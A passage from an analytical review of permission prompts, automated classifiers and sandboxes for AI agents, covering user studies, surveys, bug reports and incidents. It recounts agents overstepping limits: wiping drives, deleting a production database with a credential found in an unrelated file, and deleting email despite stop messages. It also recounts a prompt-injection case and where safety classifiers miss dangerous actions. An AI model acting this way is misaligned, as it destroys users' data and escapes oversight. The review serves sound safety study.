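These counts offer little support for the argument that a person should stay involved because people and models make different mistakes. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of auto mode's 116 misses, not 6. Perhaps the commands that auto mode missed also looked less dangerous to people.

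The 0.6-point figure applies to people who answer every prompt without knowing the model's assessment. Someone who sees only a few requests, each with a note that the model was unsure, would have more time and more reason to look closely. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice depends on people being better at deliberate review than at answering routine prompts, which the experiment did not test.

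### A simulated day with an assistant that overreached

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 US residents who did not work in software. The study had no corporate sponsor, and Yan preregistered the main analyses. Participants supervised a simulated assistant that sorted their email, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Of its 18 scripted actions, 11 were necessary for these tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes.

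Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the others to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model screening | User-written rules |
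|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The 53.9% for model screening reflects the users' decisions more than the model's. The model referred all seven overreach actions to the user, so a person approved every one that went ahead. Blocking every action it referred would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the user needed, including the ride to the airport. Auto mode's 89% measures something different, because there the model's refusal counted as the outcome. Showing people 10 prompts instead of 18 didn't make them more careful with each one, although the session may have been too short for much fatigue to develop.

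User-written rules did worst because most of them left the decision to the user. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions to users for approval, and users approved 66.8%. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

This approval rate may be high partly because "never" rules had already blocked some actions for the people most opposed to them, who therefore weren't asked about them. But that can't explain the whole difference, because even counting the automatic blocks, 60% of overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Yan could not determine why. People who have written rules may feel that they have already dealt with the risk, but the study did not ask for their reasons.

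Many participants also approved things they had earlier said they didn't want. Before the simulated day, Yan asked whether an assistant should do things like read private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch". Participants with "ask" rules later approved 24 of the 56 actions they saw that matched one of their own "never" answers. They may have changed their minds when they saw the specific case. The wording also differed, since the later prompt said only "Read your private messages", without the reminder that nobody had asked for this.

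The groups were not perfectly comparable, because Yan recruited 19 of the 35 people in the rules group after random assignment had ended, to bring it closer in size to the others. In the original random sample, however, the rules group was further behind the group that approved everything, by 25 points instead of 20. The difference between user-written rules and model screening is less certain, because it lost statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

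Yan counted overreach whether or not it did harm, so some approvals were not mistakes. Among people asked to approve or reject each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would appreciate, while only 21% let it announce the trip publicly. Excluding the airport call raises that group's catch rate from 59.6% to about 68%.

Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, despite differences in protection. Overconfidence also appeared in *Looks Fine to Me*, where programmers missed 43 hidden defects in an agent's finished code. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A lab therefore can't judge whether its safety prompts work by asking users whether they feel in control.

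### Changing what the prompt shows

Sometimes an approval request contains no sign of danger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks ordinary, so a user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

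The experiment tested four prompt designs on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per design. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Violations caught | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
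| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last design stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. It left the user to decide whether this broke the instructions.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by an adjusted estimate of 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the evidence is weak because there were so few volunteers. The plausible range ran from about 20 points fewer to 4 points more. Stating the consequence did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 of those with each design.

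People also rated the better prompts as considerably harder work than the short description. Someone who answers 50 prompts a day would spend about 14 more minutes on them with the last design than with the first. If most of those requests are harmless, the extra time could push users toward bypass mode.

### Why 13.6% and 59.6% can both be right

The testers in Anthropic's experiment and the people who approved every action in Yan's were doing quite different things.

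| | Coding testers | Simulated day |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Professional testers | People outside software |
| Text of the prompt | A command | A sentence in plain language |
| Bad requests | One per session | 7 of 18 |
| Prompts per session | Sometimes more than 50 | 18 |
| Main activity | A coding study | Judging the assistant's actions |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 59.6% |

The wording of the prompt could account for much of the gap. Hossain and colleagues raised the catch rate by 31 points by changing what the prompt showed, while keeping the share of bad requests the same. People can see what will happen from a description such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", but they have to work it out from a command, and sometimes they can't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script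 contains. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people on deception by a compromised agent and concluded that effective warnings interrupt the work and are easy to verify.

The frequency of dangerous requests probably also matters, because it changes how people should interpret a vague suspicion. Suppose dangerous requests are five times as likely to look odd to the user as harmless ones. If 7 of 18 requests are dangerous, an odd-looking one has a 76% chance of being dangerous. If only 1 in 50 is dangerous, the chance is about 9%. A careful person might refuse a request in the first case and approve the same odd-looking request in the second. For a command that could destroy a database, though, a 9% chance would still justify a closer look.

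*Looks Fine to Me* offers weak evidence that vigilance fades quickly when nothing goes wrong. Programmers found 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are very small, and overall, programmers did no better on hidden defects after an obvious failure than before one.

Session length explains much less of the difference in catch rates between the two studies. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17%, more than 40 points below the rate in Yan's study.

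The participants' main activity may have made a larger difference. Yan told people their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant". The prompt probably interrupted the coding testers during another task, and Jenkins and colleagues found that people are more likely to disregard a security message in the middle of a task. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people supervised a web agent on pages designed to manipulate visitors. They almost always examined the agent's action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. This was the researchers' observation, not a measured catch rate, but it suggests people can take an occasional, consequential prompt seriously.

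Even an attentive user may examine only what the agent presents. In 10 of 16 tasks, participants in the study by Tang and colleagues avoided more of the manipulation when supervising the agent than when browsing alone, but in two tasks they avoided less. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had chosen and never noticed the alternatives.

Differences in expertise probably don't explain the gap, since they should have favored the professional testers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers resolved 57% of hidden defects and beginners 17%, but those groups had only 7 and 6 people. Experience with coding agents made no clear difference.

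A refusal also meant different things in the two experiments. Someone who declines $12 travel insurance may just not want it, but Yan's measure counts this as blocked overreach. Participants weren't refusing at random, since the group asked to approve every action let 94% of the necessary ones go ahead. Still, the 59.6% figure partly reflects personal preference, which matters less in the other experiment because few people would want to run a clearly dangerous command.

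Anthropic's figure applies better to developers who approve commands among dozens of routine ones, and Yan's to consumers who see plain descriptions of purchases and messages. In real use, however, overreach would presumably be much rarer than 7 actions in 18, so consumers might catch a smaller share of it than Yan's participants did. None of these experiments varied how often bad requests appeared while keeping the prompts the same, a test that Hossain and colleagues recommend.

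### Permissions limited by scope

Yan's four categories were so broad that "allow" could permit unwanted actions and "never" could block useful ones. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested narrower permissions with ConLeash, a system that sits between an agent and its tools. If an agent tries to search a folder of sales documents, for example, the user can permit all searches within that folder. A later search of the user's whole home directory causes a new prompt. An ordinary "Always Allow" button for the search tool would permit both searches.

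Sixteen people each completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary buttons. In four of the six tasks, the agent eventually went beyond what the user had asked for. In one, it posted a requested summary to one Slack channel, then shared confidential personal and budget information in others.

Participants gave a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. Their earlier choices allowed ConLeash to approve 41.9% of the agent's actions without asking, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it. The figure for the ordinary buttons may be unusually low because a researcher was on a video call with participants during the sessions. Before the study, 13 of them had said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

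These results show that people will accept narrower permissions if a product offers them, but not that people then catch more overreach. ConLeash gave participants another chance to refuse when the agent crossed a boundary, but Li and colleagues do not report how often participants refused. Yan's participants approved two-thirds of the overreach that their own "ask" rules sent back to them for approval, so a second prompt may be weak protection.

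A fixed prohibition doesn't depend on the user paying attention when the agent acts. In three further tasks, participants wrote prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to interpret. However, these tasks told participants what to protect, while Yan's participants had to anticipate the risks themselves, and few of them chose "never".

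The prototype was also slow, taking an average of 4.7 seconds to classify each action. The researchers expect that preparing and storing the classifications in advance would remove most of the delay.

### Confirmations placed in the middle of a task

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied when an agent should stop for the user to check its work in order to save time. Checking every step is tedious, but an error unnoticed until the end may force the agent to redo most of the work. If an agent gets each of 10 steps right 90% of the time, it has only a 35% chance of completing them all without an error. If it goes wrong at step 2, a user who checks after step 5 has it redo four steps, while one who checks only at the end has it redo nine.

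The researchers' method estimates the total time for each possible checkpoint by adding the time needed to check the work and the expected time spent finding an error, correcting it and repeating the steps since then. It then works backward from the end of the task to choose the set of checkpoints with the lowest expected total. Earlier checks are more worthwhile when the agent is less reliable or its steps are slower.

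In a test of the schedule, 48 people from a university community supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the agent's error came early in the task and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

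Although the checkpoints interrupted people more often, 81% of participants preferred them, and 77% disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted the task. Each check was also quicker, because people had to consider only the most recent steps. People may therefore accept interruptions that save them work, even if they resent ones that seem pointless. The experiment did not compare the checkpoints with confirmation at every step, which one participant in the preliminary interviews called worse than doing the task alone.

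The schedules assumed that agents got between 87.5% and 93% of steps right, a range based on systems available in 2025. More reliable agents would need fewer checkpoints by the same calculation, and the savings would probably shrink.

Zhou and colleagues measured time and error repair, not whether people stopped dangerous actions. Their participants reviewed steps the agent had already taken, which works for a wrong item in a shopping cart but not for an email already sent to the wrong person. The researchers suggest that future versions include mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. For an irreversible action, the checkpoint would have to come before the agent acts.

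## What users report in surveys, interviews and incident reports

Usage records show whether people approved a command, but not why. *Let the Agent Do It?* examines the reasons among software practitioners, using 18 interviews between June and August 2026 and a survey of 115 people. The 107 who had noticed an agent asking for permission, or thought they might have, answered the questions about prompts.

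Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose several answers. In another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, far more than said they read the requests carefully. Some may have meant that they check only the important part, since 31.8% look at the file named in the request and 25.2% at the command or title.

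In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher. But 22.4% refuse to give blanket permission and want the agent to ask each time. Similarly, Yan's participants chose "ask" for most of the rules they wrote.

### Reasons for reading more or less closely

The type of action had the most effect on how carefully users checked requests. About 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they hadn't expected. Fewer (31%) said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. One interviewee had seen an agent ask to delete the whole C: drive, although the agent was running in a confined environment.

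Familiarity was the main reason for reading less. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Others mentioned the number of prompts, deadlines and the safety of a sandbox. One complained, "Every 10 seconds I have to click something." Another said that with three hours to deliver some code, they would test the result and ship it without reading anything.

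Reading commands less closely makes sense in a sandbox, because the sandbox limits the damage an agent can do. It is harder to justify under a deadline, which leaves users less time to read but doesn't make the command any safer.

About 62% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. Only 23% ruled out deletion altogether. Nearly everyone (98%) was more willing to grant read-only access, but that can still expose sensitive data, because a project folder may contain passwords.

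One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A user who simply answers "no" doesn't specify whether they object to the command itself or to its purpose.

### Developers who check the code but not the action

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands and changing production settings. Overall, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

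Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewing code changes and answering prompts require different kinds of judgment. A reviewer can see a finished change and return to it later, but someone answering a prompt has to predict the effect of an action that may leave no trace in the code. The developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were somewhat more careful with four of the seven types of action, perhaps because the comparisons gave them something concrete to check.

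Approving an action without close review can be reasonable if the action is familiar or harmless. The survey also had no questions about allow rules, which affect how many routine requests a developer sees.

Surprisingly, developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these 147 developers, 70% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action.

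Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. Developers who give agents more freedom may run into more problems, or developers who know about incidents may rely on watching the agent and interrupting it. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish these explanations, but its result gives little support to the idea that users will read prompts more closely after hearing about enough incidents.

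### What would make developers grant more autonomy

Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy, and analyzed 175 written answers. Two-thirds asked for more reliable work. In addition, 59% asked for at least one of three other things:

- Observable agents, which show what they are doing and why (35%)
- Bounded agents, which work within permissions and other limits (34%)
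- Reversible actions, which users can undo (19%)

One developer would give an agent broad freedom if the agent could not easily "create a large, silent failure". Permission prompts can help prevent large failures if the user recognizes the danger. They are less useful for detecting silent ones, because they show what the agent intends to do rather than what it did. Only 20% of the developers kept or checked a log of agent actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 58% wanted lasting records of this kind.

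Developers wanted some interruptions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when their instructions were ambiguous. They most often stepped in themselves because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%). About half stepped in because it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Many of the questions they would welcome are therefore about what they want done, which a prompt to approve a shell command doesn't address.

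### Four kinds of request to remove prompts

Bug reports show more precisely which prompts users want removed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 public reports about agents and files, including 205 from GitHub, where users report faults and request features. Some of the reports on Claude Code and Codex are about unwanted prompts, and these reports fall into four groups. The quotations below come from the researchers' one-line summaries.

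| What users wanted | Example |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Claude Code "falsely flags literal backticks" in quoted text as a hidden command |
| Remembered choices | Codex "ignores 'Allow every time' for file edits" |
| Longer runs without interruption | A request for "scoped auto-approve" in Claude Code, limited by time, task or number of steps |
| No checks | Codex on Windows still asks about every file write after the user turns off prompts and the sandbox |

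Only the last group wanted no checks at all, and their complaint was that a setting they had already chosen didn't work. Fixing it would not require a new decision about safety. Many complaints about remembered choices also described settings that didn't work. In one, Claude Code failed to apply saved allow rules because it misread file paths, which pushed users toward bypass mode, a much broader permission than the ones they had saved.

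Some repeated prompts may have been justified. One user had allowed every `find` command, but Claude Code prompted again whenever the agent passed the results of `find` to another program, which might do something the user had never approved. Another user made the opposite complaint, that an agent could bypass an allow rule by attaching a second command to a permitted one. A looser rule would mean fewer prompts for the first user but would make the second user's problem worse.

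Other users wanted more information or control from their prompts. One asked for readable warning labels on destructive commands. Another reported that the permission dialog scrolled past the agent's explanation before they could read it. A third objected when Codex removed a mode that asked before each edit.

These reports cannot show which kind of request is most common, because the researchers were looking for misuse of files and had no reason to collect complaints about prompts for emails or purchases.

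### Prompts and approvals in 290 reports

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks, and 83 as weaknesses that had not been shown to cause harm. They then looked for causes in the model, the surrounding program and the user's review.

Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had turned on bypass mode. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information. Six reports involved both.

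Even careful users can misjudge a request when the prompt leaves out information. In one report, Codex displayed only the first of several commands joined together, so the user couldn't know what else they were approving. Another user, by contrast, didn't read any of Claude's repeated requests to delete configuration files before approving them.

The other causes were more common, with mistakes by the model contributing to 168 reports and failures in the surrounding program to 218. The categories overlap, because a reviewer can only miss a bad command after the model has proposed one. Prompts would not have prevented harm in all 80 cases, because some users would have approved the command anyway and some of the reports describe weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone.

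Permission can also outlast the reason for giving it. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The time-limited approval that the Claude Code user requested might have prevented this if it had expired when the cleanup ended.

Of the incidents and attacks, 42% involved harm outside the project folder. Of the cases where the researchers knew whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss and 31% were easy to repair.

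### Google Antigravity with prompts switched off

In late 2025, a photographer and graphic designer from Greece told The Register that Antigravity, Google's coding agent, had deleted everything on his D: drive (*Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence*, 2025). He was using it to build a program that would sort his photos by rating, and had turned on Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without asking. The agent was trying to clear the project's cache when it deleted the files, bypassing the Recycle Bin. He could not recover them, but he had copies of most of them on another drive.

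A prompt would have given the user a chance to stop the command, though perhaps not a good one. He was not a developer and knew only a little about web programming. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes the deletion to a fault in how the command handled quotation marks around a folder path, so the text on the screen might have seemed to name the right folder.

The user accepted some blame for trusting the tool but also blamed Google for "zero guardrails against obviously dangerous commands". A built-in block on erasing a whole drive would not have relied on his knowledge or attention. To work here, it would have had to check which folder the command would actually reach. Google told The Register that it was investigating.

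The problem may persist. In a post titled *CRITICAL BUG* on Google's forum, a user reported that Antigravity erased an entire C: drive in July 2026, including Windows, without asking for confirmation.

### An instruction that OpenClaw lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and other chores, to suggest messages to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

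The instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens the earlier part of a session to make room for new material. The shortened version left out her instruction, and OpenClaw began deleting email. She sent three messages between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. telling it to stop, but it kept deleting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

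Yue called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Tom's Hardware makes a similar criticism, that an instruction given in the main chat was almost certain to be forgotten eventually. But an ordinary user could easily mistake such an instruction for a real control, because it resembles a permission prompt and behaves like one on a small task.

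The two differ in what enforces them. If the surrounding program had required approval for each deletion, compaction could not have removed the requirement. Yue's case was not unusual. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 28 reports in which instructions had dropped out of the agent's working text, and 38 in which the instructions were still there but the model did not follow them. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenClaw told Yue it would add her request as a permanent rule. That would help when instructions drop out of the working text, but not when the model fails to follow instructions that are still there.

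### A database deleted without a prompt

On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane) gives the founder's account. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

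The agent searched for a way to do so and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and had not realized it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's programming interface did not require confirmation. Crane does not say whether Cursor was set to require approval before running commands.

Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website. The programming interface deleted volumes immediately because automated scripts relied on that behavior. The safeguard was designed for people using the website, so it didn't apply to the agent, which used the programming interface.

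Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to its API, a change it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Scripts can still run without waiting for a person, and nobody has to recognize a dangerous command in advance. The delay only helps if someone notices the loss within 48 hours. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, so the delay would have been long enough.

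A delay can let users recover a deleted volume, but it can't undo some other harms, such as an agent sending a password to an attacker.

### How much harm prompts prevented

None of these sources can show how often prompts work. The two surveys rely on people's own descriptions of their attention, and neither compared the answers with records of what people did. Respondents may overstate their attention because few people like to admit to carelessness, and someone who reads every request may still not recognize a dangerous one.

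Both surveys also relied on volunteers, who may have stronger opinions about agents than other users. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept only 203 after removing duplicates, incomplete answers and responses that seemed rushed or suspicious. This screening probably improved the data, but it may also have removed some honest people who answered quickly.

Incident accounts have different weaknesses. Futurism cautions that Crane's story relies heavily on the agent's explanation of what it did. A model's "confession" can be convincing but wrong about what caused its behavior. Early accounts can also misjudge the damage. Crane wrote his post while the data still seemed lost, but Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all of it. The Register recounts a 2025 case in which the coding service Replit said it could not restore a customer's deleted database, but the customer then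 restored it.

People can also exaggerate an incident when they retell it. A speaker at a technology conference said that OpenClaw had deleted Yue's "entire inbox", but the commands in her screenshot targeted older messages that were not on a list to keep.

Collections of incidents also don't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Automatic approval contributed to 28% of the 290 reports, close to the 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. This similarity doesn't show that bypass mode adds no risk, because only 97 of the reports concern Claude Code, many describe weaknesses rather than accidents, and people may use bypass mode for different work than other modes. Users who lose files after turning off the prompts may also be less likely to report it out of embarrassment, or more likely to report it to warn others.

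The largest gap in this evidence is the harm that prompts prevented, because people rarely file a report when nothing happens. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes one such case, in which a user asked GitHub Copilot to move a file, Copilot proposed deleting the entire folder, and the user stopped it at the permission prompt.

Incident reports don't show how much harm prompts prevent, because they leave out the commands that users refused. Suppose that users who see prompts encounter 100 destructive commands and approve 40. If everyone reports the damage, a collection will contain 40 incidents. It would contain the same number if users had encountered only 40 destructive commands and approved them all, even though the prompts stopped most of the harm in the first case and none in the second. Product logs allow a better estimate because they include refusals.

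## Tests of automated review and sandboxes as replacements for prompts

A lab can run thousands of recorded actions past an automated reviewer and count its mistakes, which would be hard to do with busy users. Anthropic and OpenAI both published such tests in 2026. Each company's reviewer checks only some of the agent's actions, so knowing which ones helps in interpreting the results.

### How auto mode decides

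Anthropic's documentation gives the order in which Claude Code's auto mode handles an action:

1. The user's own deny rules, ask rules and narrow allow rules come first.
2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without review, with a few exceptions, such as edits to protected files.
3. Almost everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a second model, called the classifier.

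The classifier first runs a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block if uncertain. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reviews the same information again with reasoning, then clears or blocks it.

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue, normally without interrupting the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

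In one example from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of development in a project). The agent listed the branches on the team's server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. Auto mode would block that command because deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

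The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the web pages and files it has read. Anthropic left out the explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and it left out the contents because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. When the company included both, the classifier did worse on overreach. When it gave the classifier only the proposed actions, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

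This design sometimes gives the classifier too little context. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

### Remaining friction and remaining risk

When an automated reviewer replaces prompts, its false positives (harmless actions it blocks) measure the remaining friction, and its false negatives (dangerous actions it allows) measure the remaining risk. Anthropic published figures for both in March 2026.

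| | Fast filter alone | Filter and slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreach missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, from 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check cut wrong blocks from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 actions, but it also allowed some dangerous actions that the filter had correctly flagged. With the filter alone, Claude Code would have missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked about 1 harmless action in 12, which might have driven some users back to bypass mode.

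The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents about nine missed cases in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also came only from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward. It therefore excluded overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to detect. In Anthropic's later experiment with paid testers, people rarely caught the commands that auto mode missed.

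Anthropic judged 17% to be a large improvement for people who would otherwise use bypass mode, and arguably a step backward for those who carefully review every action. The paid testers' low catch rate suggests that few people review that carefully, at least for routine commands.

A false positive usually leads to one retry, so users may barely notice it. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial. Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but false positives alone could explain it. If each session had 26 actions and auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless ones, about 10% of sessions would include a denial even if the classifier never caught anything dangerous.

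### Vague requests mistaken for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might then try a force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared copy and can destroy other people's work. The classifier might take the request as permission for the force-push, even though the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action.

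Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic says its current rules treat "force-push this branch" as authorization for a force-push, but not "clean up the repo". Saying only "you can force-push", without naming the branch, does not lift the block either. An approval normally covers one action.

It is uncertain how much the explicit rules help. The March version already had an instruction that a request to clean up branches did not authorize deleting them in bulk, and the classifier still made this kind of mistake. Independent tests also concentrate on requests that leave the scope or risk of an action unclear. One such test is AmPermBench, which *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used to evaluate auto mode.

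Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the limit. But it finds the limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long session, much as OpenClaw lost Summer Yue's instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that needs a firm guarantee.

### Actions that auto mode never approves

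Since the March preview, Anthropic has added "hard denies", categories of action that the classifier should block whatever the user says. The built-in category covers sending code, passwords or other private data to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode and answer a prompt, or run the command themselves. Organizations can add their own categories.

A hard deny avoids the main error in the March tests because no user request counts as consent, but it still relies on the classifier to recognize that an action belongs to the denied category. A deny rule in the settings applies before the classifier evaluates the action, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgment, but it can only match actions that someone described in advance.

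For most destructive actions, auto mode applies a milder block that a specific request from the user can override. These actions include force-pushes, production deployments and mass deletions in cloud storage.

Claude Code also sends some requests directly to the user, including requests to use connected tools that need the user's consent or for which an organization requires approval. Codex has a similar exception for requests to control desktop apps, which OpenAI's reviewer does not handle.

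Some customers have added exceptions to auto mode for messages to other people. In Anthropic's customer stories, an engineering manager at Garner Health set auto mode to never approve sending an email or Slack message. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but switches to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request. Neither had tired of prompts for these actions, which come up less often than shell commands and are easier to judge.

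### Serious harm in flagged sessions

The figures from March come from a classifier's answers on test sets. In August, Anthropic compared real sessions under auto mode and manual approval. It used sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database.

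Among the flagged sessions, harm that the user had not explicitly requested reached that level or higher in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic checked.

However, users chose their own mode, probably not at random. An engineer at Gusto told Anthropic that he switches out of auto mode when he works on production systems, to check each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more work in which a mistake could reach a severity of 7. Manual approval would then look worse even if it prevented more harm than auto mode would have on the same tasks. The comparison may also be biased against auto mode, because people use it for longer tasks, which give the agent more opportunities to do damage.

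The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many it flagged in each mode or what led to a flag. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automatic ones. At Anthropic's rates, serious harm would have occurred in about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged automatic ones, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. If an attempt that auto mode blocked could trigger a flag, the automatic group would contain many sessions in which nothing harmful happened.

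"Manual approval" may also have involved less review than the name suggests, because users' broadest allow rules stay in force in that mode, while auto mode suspends them. Part of the gap could therefore come from commands that no one reviewed in the manual sessions. That part matters to a lab choosing a default, but it is weak evidence about people who read their prompts.

The results make it harder to argue that ordinary manual approval is clearly safer, but they don't establish that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half. Comparing only sessions that touched production systems would remove some of the bias, and random assignment would remove most of it. Anthropic could have delayed the new default for a randomly chosen group of users, much as Google showed different Chrome warnings to randomly chosen groups.

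### More pull requests and fewer interruptions

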